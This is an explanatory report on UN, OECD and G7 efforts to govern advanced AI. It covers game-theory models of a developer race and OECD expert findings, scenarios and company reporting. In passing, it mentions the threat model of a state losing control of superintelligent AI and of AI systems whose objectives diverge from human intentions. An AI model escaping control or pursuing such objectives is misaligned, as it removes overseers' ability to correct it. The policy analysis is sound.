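# Proposals for governing AGI at the United Nations and the OECD, and how they treat the risk of an AI race

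## What an AI race is and what the UN and OECD can do about it

The United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are two of the main forums where governments work out common rules for artificial intelligence. The UN has 193 member states and covers issues from peace and security to human rights. The OECD, based in Paris, has 38 mostly wealthy member countries that compare policies and set standards for one another. Since 2019 both have issued principles and expert reports on AI, and the UN has added resolutions, a scientific panel and a dialogue among governments. Scientists, former officials and some heads of AI companies have asked for firmer rules on the most powerful systems. Much of the argument is about whether the builders of these systems are racing one another at the expense of safety, and whether an international body could slow them.

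Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks, although the wording varies between documents. Academic work on races often uses a stronger term, artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines ASI as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Rules for frontier AI apply to products already on sale, but applying a rule to AGI first requires a test of whether a system qualifies.

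Race dynamics are a form of competition in which each developer or state cuts caution because it fears that a rival will get ahead. Hard competition alone is not a race, since firms can compete on price and quality and still finish their safety tests. Typically, the competitors would accept a slower pace if they could count on everyone else to do the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives an example from the World Economic Forum of January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. An arms race is the same dynamic between states competing for military power.

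### Three races under one name

People often use "the AI race" to mean different contests. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) distinguishes races between companies alone, between companies backed by states, and directly between states. Separating races between states for economic and strategic influence from those for military power also helps in judging what an international body can do.

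Companies race for customers, investment and staff. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, this happens especially where states leave companies broad autonomy and ignore the risks. Governments can intervene in such a race through ordinary law, by fining a firm or keeping its product off the market. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and several rival chief executives backed him. Critics answered that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes both the appeal and this objection.

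States compete for an economic and strategic lead through subsidies, export controls and efforts to attract talent. Coming second in this competition may be tolerable since, as *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out, a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from building it first, much as with earlier general-purpose technologies.

An arms race has higher stakes, because a state that falls behind may fear for its survival. It may also attack, since, as Katzke and Futerman note, a state unable to keep pace has a motive to disrupt its rival's programme before the rival finishes. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on dilemmas from game theory, includes a similar scenario on a smaller scale. A defence minister is negotiating limits on drones that kill without human confirmation. The two countries stay at rough parity if both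 keep the limits, but either can gain a decisive edge in the air by secretly accelerating.

These contests overlap, since the same companies often supply the same models to civilian and military customers. But a fine that deters a company may not deter a military, and a weapons treaty does not stop competing chatbot companies from skipping tests.

### A two-player example

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple model of the problem. Suppose that two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful (to test fully, and to wait when the tests go badly) or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, with higher numbers being better.

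| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by racing. A gets more by racing in both cases, so A races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they would get by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a matrix with the same structure to present the reasoning of those who want their country to race, then disputes that the matrix describes the real situation.

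Suppose an authority punishes racing. It detects a racer with probability p and imposes a penalty F, measured in the same units as the payoffs, so a racer loses pF on average. Against a careful rival, racing now yields 4 − pF and being careful yields 3. Against a racing rival, racing yields 2 − pF and being careful yields 1. In both cases being careful is better when pF exceeds 1, so each side is careful whatever the other does. If inspectors catch half of all racers, the penalty must exceed 2; if they catch one in ten, it must exceed 10; and if they cannot detect racing at all, no penalty is large enough.

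Developers' incentives can also change without a penalty. Suppose both developers come to believe that a rushed system may fail disastrously, and that this risk lowers the value of winning the race from 4 to 2.5. (If disaster is worth 0, a 37.5 per cent chance of it does this, and any chance above 25 per cent lowers the value below 3.) Each developer then prefers to be careful if its rival is careful (3 rather than 2.5) and to race if its rival races (2 rather than 1). Both being careful and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one comes about depends on what each developer expects of the other. If q is A's estimate of the chance that B will be careful, being careful gives A an average of 3q + (1 − q) and racing gives 2.5q + 2(1 − q), so being careful is better for A when q is above two thirds. The same holds for B, so both will be careful if each thinks the other is more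 than two-thirds likely to be.

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. The example understates the danger of racing, because disaster can strike only a developer who races alone. If every race carried the same 37.5 per cent chance of ruin for both sides, each developer would get 1.25 if both raced, a careful developer who lost to a racer would get 0.625, and the trust needed would fall to about 56 per cent.

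The main dispute is over which of the two games describes the real contest. Katzke and Futerman argue for the trust dilemma, starting from an assumption that advocates of a race make themselves, that ASI would overpower any military on earth. If so, rivals have reason to strike before the project is complete, a loss of control would threaten the state that built it, and whoever ran the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. A state that recognized these dangers would hold back if it believed that others would too.

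They concede that a sensible government might still build ASI. For example, the United States might see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own ASI, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States abstains. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. Because this decision depends on what the United States believes about China, they propose a way of checking that neither side has a project.

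A fuller model reaches a similar division. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of top development speed. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading model is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Everything then depends on the danger of racing, which the model expresses as a single effective rate of disaster:

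- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe common pace and all-out racing is stable;
- between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable;
- above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not.

The middle band, where the outcome depends on the firms' expectations, has a width of (1 − g)β, so it grows with the harm that rivals do to each other's profits. One of their numerical cases falls in this band. When the firms start level, the formula gives each firm 0.4 from lasting restraint and about 0.345 from permanent racing. But a leader that slows for a while against a rival that never does gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, a loss of about 1.5 per cent. Even that small loss is enough to keep any firm from slowing first.

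### Three ways to restrain a race

An institution can try to move the players from racing to taking care by changing what they believe about the payoffs, what they know about each other's conduct, or the payoffs themselves.

Shared science works by changing beliefs. The drop from 4 to 2.5 required only a common view that rushing is dangerous, without inspectors or fines. An assessment that both rivals trust could in principle create that view. Each rival must also know that the other shares it, because a developer that sees the danger but doubts that its rival does will expect the rival to race. But the evidence may not support caution, and a finding that the danger is small would push the players back towards the prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions are moving towards caution, and cite expert statements and polls, including a finding that 64 per cent of Americans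 oppose building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Polls are weak evidence, though, of what the leaders of a great power believe when they set its AI policy.

Transparency and verification give assurance. Transparency means that developers disclose what they are building, and verification means that one party can check that another is keeping an agreement, for instance by inspecting data centres or monitoring the chips inside them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival can see it. In part of the middle band, firms hold back only if this lag is short enough, because a long lag lets a firm that cheats build a lead before its rival can respond.

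More openness does not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can stop for good but cannot be sure their rivals are rational. They show that quicker detection also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, better detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and only a further improvement restores it.

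States have a second reason to resist inspection. An inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, regard this as the main reason arms control is rare. The problem is worst for technologies that have both civilian and military uses and are used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is therefore unlikely to succeed, but they expect a dedicated ASI project to be easier to distinguish from other AI work and keep separate from it. That may be optimistic if ASI is developed from ordinary commercial models, trained in the same facilities as other AI systems.

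The remaining approach is to change the payoffs, with penalties for racing or rewards for care. Market access can serve as either. A firm that must pass a safety test before it can sell in a large economy gains less by rushing. Governments already regulate companies this way, but the approach looks much weaker between great powers. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change how they rank the outcomes when national survival is at stake. On that view, penalties suit mainly the commercial race and assurance the military one.

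### What the simple game leaves out

The numbers in the example are invented. As *Against racing to AGI* cautions about its own matrices, only the order of the payoffs is meaningful. The order is enough to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma, but not to determine how large a penalty must be or how much trust is enough. The thresholds of 1 and two thirds therefore illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates.

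Real competitors are also unequal. Roussel and colleagues model a frontrunner and a laggard, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level, the fear of being overtaken is strongest and both will most likely race. When the gap is wider, the frontrunner may have good reason to pause while the laggard races on because it sees racing as its only chance. The symmetric table has no equivalent of this case. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

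Real players also meet repeatedly, which helps restraint because each side can threaten to resume racing if the other cheats. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that if safety research is already far enough behind, the leading firm races permanently, even under the strategy designed to sustain restraint.

An AI race has more than two players, although two is a fair first approximation for states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent, and China 15 per cent, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. But each government oversees several competing companies, and it cannot promise other countries that those companies will show restraint unless it can enforce that restraint at home. A third country could also welcome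 developers that want to escape an agreement between the United States and China.

### What the UN can decide, and whom it binds

All these approaches need a legal instrument, and the instruments available to the UN differ greatly in how strongly they bind states. The United Nations Charter opens membership to all peace-loving states that accept its obligations, and almost every state is a member, including the United States and China.

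Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds of the members present and voting. Other questions need a simple majority, and members often agree a text by consensus without a vote. The Charter only lets the Assembly "make recommendations" on the conduct of states. A resolution can still have practical effects, because the Assembly controls the UN's budget and can create new bodies, such as a panel of scientists. Resolutions are therefore well suited to shared science and discussion. They are also easy to introduce. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that member states may introduce them at any time, as the United States did with the first one on AI and China did soon after.

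The Security Council can go much further. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions, and where it finds a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force. Many of its resolutions, however, only urge or recommend. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not block a resolution. In the example, the Council is the only UN body that could impose a penalty F on any state, but the two states with most of the computing power can each veto it.

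Unlike an Assembly resolution, a treaty can impose duties, inspections and penalties. It binds only the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying. States that stay out remain free to race, and parties can often withdraw after giving notice. The Assembly may negotiate or endorse the text, but its vote cannot replace a state's own ratification. Companies do not normally become parties, so governments have to turn the treaty into national law before it constrains a company's laboratory.

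Nighat Dad, a digital-rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow AI development lies with a few AI companies and the governments that host them. In the same article, Oweke said that any UN role beyond convening frank discussions depends on persuading Washington to invest in the organisation, which he called "an extremely uphill task". On either view, a treaty is still possible, but the decision rests with national governments.

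### The OECD and the summits

The OECD, whose study of future AI risks includes competitive races, has fewer members than the UN and a different voting rule. Its founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), provides for binding decisions and for recommendations. Both require the mutual agreement of all members, each with one vote. If a member abstains, the others can still adopt the text, but it does not apply to that member. Any member can in effect veto a text by objecting, though this obstructs less among 38 governments with broadly similar economies than it would among the UN's 193 members.

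For AI, the OECD chose the softer instrument. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a political commitment and is not legally binding. Adhering governments are expected to do their best to carry it out, but they face no fine or sanction if they do not. In the game, this leaves F at zero, though the Recommendation can still shape beliefs and make conduct easier to compare across countries.

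The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Israel and much of the European Union are members of the OECD, but China, India and Russia are not. Members must agree unanimously to invite a new one, and applicants can wait years. Ukraine began a formal programme of work with the organisation in 2023 and was still hoping for candidate status when it submitted an updated application in June 2026 (Eruygur, 2026, *Ukraine submits updated OECD membership bid*). Non-members may adhere to a Recommendation without joining, so China could legally do so. Unless it does, an OECD standard can help American, European, Japanese and Korean developers to trust one another, but they will not learn from it what a Chinese rival is doing.

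Host governments also convene a series of AI summits separate from the UN and the OECD. These took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Both China and the United States signed the first declaration, but none of the summit declarations is legally binding.

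## The OECD's AI Principles and its study of future risks

The OECD's member governments negotiated a set of AI principles, which adherents make a political commitment to follow. Separately, OECD staff asked outside experts what more capable AI systems might bring. The risk of an AI race comes up only in this expert work, which commits nobody to anything.

### The principles and their 2024 revision

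OECD ministers adopted the Recommendation on AI in May 2019. It contains ten principles, which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standards on AI. Five are for the people and organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI systems, and cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Under the other five, governments should invest in research, support the data and computing that AI depends on, shape a favourable policy environment, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally. The principles apply to all kinds of AI, set no separate duties for frontier models, and do not mention AGI.

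All 36 countries that then belonged to the OECD adhered, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. When ministers revised the text in May 2024, it had 47 adherents, including the European Union. China was not one of them, but in June 2019 it had joined the other G20 governments in welcoming a set of AI principles based on the OECD's. The original wording therefore has some standing in China, India and Russia too. The 2024 additions do not, because the G20 text predates them.

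The 2019 safety principle required AI systems to function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. In 2024 governments added that there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. They also extended the principles to cover deliberate misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose.

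The override clause does little to address the risk of a race. It concerns the ability to stop a system, but a developer that can stop its system may choose not to while its rivals keep selling theirs. The clause also does not cover the earlier decision whether to train a more powerful model or wait.

The principles encourage competition between developers. Under them, governments should review their rules to promote innovation and competition for trustworthy AI. The word "trustworthy" suggests that firms should compete on safety as well as capability, which they may do if buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. No clause addresses rivalry that leads developers to cut their testing or calls for governments to agree on a pace of development. The closest is the principle on international cooperation, under which governments should share knowledge, promote global technical standards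 and develop comparable indicators. Technical standards could restrain a race if every serious competitor had to meet them, but adherents have not promised to make them compulsory.

### The closed workshop of October 2022

On 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the OECD held a closed workshop on future risks from AI, as part of a wider project on global existential risks. The eleven outside experts included staff of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to report what people said but not who said it.

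The experts agreed that an important milestone on the way to AGI would come when developers combined large models with reinforcement learning, a technique that rewards desired actions, and let the resulting systems act directly in the world, for example through the internet. They also discussed a simpler milestone, based on whether language models wrote below, at or above the human level.

Participants also agreed that future AI, whether narrow or general, could create critical and potentially existential risks. Many of these risks grow steadily as AI becomes more capable and more widely deployed, so participants wanted governments to address them early. Their examples included cyberweapons, mass persuasion and unreliable AI in chemical or nuclear plants. However, they acknowledged that very little was understood about how significant the risks were.

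On competition, the experts worried about the market having too few companies rather than about a race among companies. They expected models to need ever more data and computing power, which would keep a few large companies dominant. They said governments should focus on this concentration of power because it could let AI developers make decisions without accountability and force policymakers to react hastily once models were in use.

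Some of their other remarks come close to describing a race. They concluded that work on assuring safety had not kept up with capabilities, and that insufficient global communication was holding back all the major AI actors. They also mentioned possible incentives to use poorly tested systems in critical infrastructure. The OECD's summary does not attribute any of this to developers' fear of being overtaken, but an OECD report published two years later does.

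### The Expert Group on AI Futures

In July 2023 the OECD announced a standing Expert Group on AI Futures. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official.

The OECD Council, where member governments sit, makes the organisation's decisions. Below it, a committee on digital policy oversees a working party of government delegates on AI. The expert group informally advises that working party and the OECD's staff. It can propose policies, but they become OECD commitments only if governments adopt them.

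The OECD described AGI in its concept note for the group as the point where AI could surpass human intelligence in a wide range of activities. This is stricter than the usual definition, because a system that only matched people would not qualify. The OECD acknowledged that views differed on whether and when AGI would arrive, but claimed a broad consensus among experts that governments should plan for AGI and mitigate its risks well before it is developed.

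The members sounded less united when they met in June 2024. According to the OECD (2024) summary, several wanted a dedicated workstream on AGI and asked what would happen if it arrived by 2027 or sooner. Others questioned whether AGI was a coherent concept, or thought it already received too much attention from both doomsayers and utopians. One participant argued that big technology companies often drive the discussion to secure funding, and that systems well short of AGI could still pose tremendous challenges. Another wanted the group to begin with the risks best supported by evidence.

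These doubts weaken the case for rules that apply only to AGI, but racing remains a concern because developers can skip tests on ordinary commercial models too. If talk of AGI helps companies raise money, it may also intensify the race, since each large funding round gives rivals a reason to seek another.

The group collected a long list of risks, benefits and policies, then shortened it. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) describes a plan to take stock of these, choose priorities, develop scenarios, and write recommendations for governments to review. The first survey of members covered 131 items, which the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) divides into 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. By June 2024 the list had 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, and a draft report reduced each category to ten.

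The group therefore kept about a quarter of the risks and 15 per cent of the policy options. It considered the ten chosen risks more important than most of the alternatives, but their selection does not show how likely the harms are. To estimate likelihood, the OECD's foresight staff planned a separate exercise with Hypermind, a forecasting company, to compare the experts' probabilities with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction who need not know much about AI.

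### Race dynamics in the November 2024 report

The group's work led to the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published on 14 November 2024. The OECD's summary of the report, *AI's potential futures*, lists competitive race dynamics third among the ten risks, after cyberattacks and manipulation. Companies and countries competing to develop AI may put speed before safety, test inadequately and release systems that could do harm.

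The underlying problem is that developers invest too little in safety. A developer pays the full cost of longer testing, including sales lost to faster rivals, while much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on other people. Racing can also worsen other risks on the list, such as systems whose objectives do not match human intentions and governments that cannot keep up with the technology. The summary describes all ten risks as present today, so the OECD's concern about racing does not depend on AGI being near or even possible.

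Mitigating race dynamics is the fifth of ten policy actions. The OECD proposes that governments work together on global safety standards that would prevent competition from driving unsafe practices. The report numbers its risks and policy actions but does not present the order as a ranking, so the race's position as third risk and fifth action does not indicate how urgent it is. The report's official abstract gives five examples of priority risks and four of policy priorities, and the race is not among them.

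As the summary puts it, the action on racing is a goal with few details. It does not settle what the standards would require, who would check them, or what would happen to a developer that ignored them. Some of the other actions fill part of the gap:

- Clear liability rules would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, so rushing would become less profitable. This works less well for a disaster so large that no company could cover the damage.
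- Mandatory disclosure of how developers built and tested their models would let regulators, and to some extent rivals, see who was cutting corners.
- Public funding for safety research could make caution cheaper. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, faster safety research allows a faster safe pace, so restraint becomes stable at lower levels of danger.

Another action may make an AI race harder to slow. To prevent excessive concentration of power, the OECD wants governments to ensure fair competition and support technology that is available to all. More competitors would weaken any single company's control over AI, but each company would have to trust more rivals before it could slow down without fear of falling behind. Common safety standards could reconcile these aims if new entrants also had to meet them, though the cost of compliance might keep some entrants out.

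In the second of the ten actions, the OECD calls for red lines, meaning explicit bans on AI applications that could severely infringe human rights or are prone to misuse. These bans restrict how people use AI, so a company could obey all of them and still race to build the most powerful model. Campaigners in 2025 also sought limits on how AI systems themselves behave.

The expert group met on the day the report came out. Yuko Harayama presented proposals for 2025. She headed a centre in Tokyo supporting the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative that had joined forces with the OECD. According to the OECD, the proposals included a study of AI agents, a project on safety by design, and a search for technically achievable and politically feasible red lines in high-risk industries. One expert considered the red-lines project timely because bans in the European Union's AI Act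 would soon take effect, but warned that such provisions could restrict useful applications. None of the three projects was about race dynamics. The discussion came to focus on scenarios of future AI capabilities and their effects on particular sectors.

At the same meeting, researchers presented early results of an OECD survey on thresholds for advanced AI. A threshold is a level of risk, capability or computing power above which extra duties apply. The survey drew responses from 166 experts, and another 45 people answered a public consultation. Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that a good threshold should be enforceable and open to outside verification. However, the presenters reported disagreement about what should happen when a developer crosses one. This matters for an agreement between rivals, because a threshold without consequences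 does not reduce the profit from racing.

At the June meeting, one expert suggested that companies that rent out computing power might help with enforcement by stepping in when they see warning signs in AI development, as a bank can suspend an account when a card payment looks fraudulent. This would cover developers that depend on rented computers, but not a company that owns its data centres, unless an outsider could inspect them.

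### Four scenarios for 2030

The scenarios of AI capabilities appeared in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, interviewed nine technical experts, reviewed research and extrapolated from past trends. The Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed their drafts. They described four broad possibilities:

| Scenario | What leading AI systems can do in 2030 | What people still do |
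|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with persistent errors | Write detailed prompts, supply context and review the work |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take people about a month | Set high-level directions and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people on most or all cognitive abilities | Collaborate where necessary |

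Hobbs and colleagues compared the scenarios using nine OECD indicators of AI capability, each on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In the fastest scenario, AI reaches 5 on language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, learning and vision, but only 4 on physical manipulation and robotic intelligence.

The OECD study uses the term AGI only for a variant of this scenario in which AI scores 5 on all nine indicators. In a further variant, superintelligence, AI exceeds human level on the first seven. By this definition of AGI, a system could do every kind of desk work as well as a person, including AI research, and still not qualify because the robots it controlled were clumsy. Under the more common definition, which only requires AI to be able to do most cognitive tasks, the systems in the fastest scenario would already be AGI. An agreement that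 took effect when AGI was reached would therefore start later if governments used the OECD's indicators to define it, possibly long after AI systems had begun to speed up their own development.

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the scenarios. Their experts expected AI performance in 2030 to be consistent with slowing or continuing progress, but all considered a wide range plausible. Some thought acceleration, or even superintelligence, could come by 2030. Others doubted AI would reach human capabilities within decades.

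The scenarios diverge so far because small changes in the rate of progress compound. Part of the extrapolation uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task, timed by how long it takes a human, an AI system can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. For software engineering, this length had doubled about every seven months. If that pace holds for the 57 months from October 2025, when the paper's evidence ends, to mid-2030, the length doubles about eight times and grows roughly 280-fold. In the fastest scenario, each doubling takes about 10 per cent less time than the one before. Starting from seven months, n doublings then take 70(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so the length doubles about 16 times in the same period and grows around 65,000-fold. The extrapolation has limits, since this formula implies an infinite number of doublings within 70 months.

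Newer estimates of the doubling time are shorter than seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days since 2024. If that rate held until mid-2030, it would produce more than 19 doublings, more than in the OECD's accelerating case. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time, which would produce between 13 and 14 doublings. These rates may not last, and success on test tasks does not guarantee success at a real job. But a government that used the OECD's "continues" case as its forecast would be planning for slower progress than these measurements imply.

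Hobbs and colleagues list possible causes of acceleration, including technical breakthroughs, AI assistants that help develop AI, rising investment, and policies that speed development, deliberately or not. They do not list competition between developers, although it could drive the investment and some of the policies. They conclude that policymakers should consider the full range of trajectories.

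That advice is sensible for planning schools or labour markets, but it may not reduce the pressure to race. Uncertainty about AGI is a reason for a cautious government to prepare, but a government that fears its rival may be closer than it appears has a reason to hurry.

### Does informing governments restrain a race?

The OECD can be criticised for identifying the race and then adopting nothing to restrain it. Ministers could not have acted on the report's findings when they revised the Recommendation, because the report appeared six months later. But the report recommends global safety standards, which are the sort of text the OECD exists to draft. The expert group's next major product, a set of capability scenarios, did not advance that recommendation.

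In the OECD's defence, the experts had no mandate to bind anyone, and advice can influence policy without being binding. Participants in the 2022 workshop wanted the OECD to be a neutral authority that would gather information, assess risks and build consensus. Its work appears to have reached people who make or inform policy. The OECD reports that the expert group's scenarios were a key input to a meeting of its Global Strategy Group on the future of AI governance. According to a notice alongside the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the trajectories paper also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

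Influence of this kind could matter in a trust dilemma. The OECD's papers can help persuade a government that racing is dangerous, but they do much less to assure it that its rivals agree, because no government has to endorse them. The trajectories paper says it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries, and the web summary of the 2024 report has a similar notice. If either document persuades officials in Washington, officials in Beijing do not learn of it. A declaration adopted by consensus among the members would be a clearer signal, even without penalties.

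Consensus would be hard to reach. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* describes a session where OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann appeared with Russell and ministers from Singapore and Malaysia. The tone was collaborative, but there was notable tension over the race between AI companies and the difficulty of slowing down.

China's absence from the OECD is a good reason not to expect the organisation to settle an arms race. It is a weaker reason not to act on the commercial race, since many of the leading AI companies are American and the United States is a member. OECD governments could agree on a common standard for testing models before release and enforce it through their own laws, without waiting for China. The OECD's practical work with AI companies has so far been milder. It runs a framework through which they voluntarily report how they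 follow a G7 code of conduct.

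## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and OECD company reporting

The Group of Seven (G7) wrote the code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, whereas the OECD's AI Principles commit governments. The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in their meetings. Company reports on the code could in theory give rival developers some assurance about one another. How much assurance they give depends on what a competitor can learn from them.

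### From Hiroshima to the OECD

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. They issued the code of conduct and a set of guiding principles on 30 October 2023, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Digital ministers made both part of a wider policy framework that December.

The code is voluntary. It sets out 11 actions for developers, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, authenticating content and developing technical standards (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). It doesn't limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build it, so a company that took all 11 actions hastily could still race.

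The code was voluntary, so the G7 wanted a way to see who followed it. At Trento in March 2024, ministers promised to develop one with the OECD's help. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), a G7 working group then asked the OECD how to monitor the companies that chose to apply the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris AI summit. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All 13 eventually reported, but Amazon did so six months after the April deadline.

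Many governments outside the G7 now support the process. Bogen and colleagues count 57 countries and one region in its Friends Group, but membership does not require a government to make its companies report.

### What companies answer and what the OECD checks

The original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven parts. Companies describe how they identify and manage risks, how they secure their systems, and what they publish about their models. They also cover internal governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and work towards wider social goals. Almost every question takes a free-text answer, and there is no page limit.

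The OECD asks companies several questions that bear on racing: how they test whether a system is ready to leave development, how the results affect what they do next, and how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to copy the model). It does not ask how long the tests took, whether the company has ever delayed a release because of them, or what it would do if a rival moved first, though those answers would best distinguish a careful developer from a racing one.

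To take part, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another country that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. China is none of these, so developers based there cannot report.

The OECD publishes each report in full under the company's name. Under the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff first check that the company is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They may ask for unpublished supporting information, but they do not assess whether the answers are true. The company attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge.

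A company that does not take part misses out only on a listing under the "HAIP Brand", a display of names and logos on the OECD's website. The listing does not certify that a company complies with the code. The OECD may remove a company that gave inaccurate information, acted inconsistently with its report, or went more than a year without submitting a new one. It cannot fine companies, and the rules do not provide for inspections, so a false answer would probably be exposed only by a journalist, a whistleblower or a competitor. In the two-player game, both the chance of detection p and the penalty F are therefore small.

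### Who reported in 2026

At the end of November 2026, the OECD listed 35 reports for the year, compared with 25 in the first round. It published 31 on 2 October and the other four in November.

| Country | Organisations reporting in 2026 |
|---|---|
| France (10) | Artefact, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Jus Mundi, Karavela, Malt, Odysai, OneTreck, RATP, Zaion |
| Japan (8) | Cognisant, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten, Ubie |
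| United States (7) | Anthropic, Felaris Global, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, SUHUL and, apparently, Google |
| Canada (4) | Cohere, League, OpenText, TELUS |
| South Korea (2) | By My Side Labs, Fayston Preparatory School |
| One each | Criteo (Luxembourg), Data Privacy and AI (Germany), Infosys (India), MGOIT (Romania) |

Most of these organisations are not in a race to AGI. For example, RATP runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston is a school. The ten French organisations account for roughly all of the growth since 2025. They joined in the year France held the G7 presidency, and no French organisation had reported in the first round.

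Meta and xAI have not reported in either round, although both signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. In May, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including Mistral AI, a French developer of general-purpose models. By the end of November, Mistral and more than half of the others had not reported. Amazon and SoftBank had also pledged, but their latest reports, from 2025, were more than a year old. These gaps matter because a careful company worries most about the rival it knows least about, and would still worry about a developer that had published no report even if four others had published good ones.

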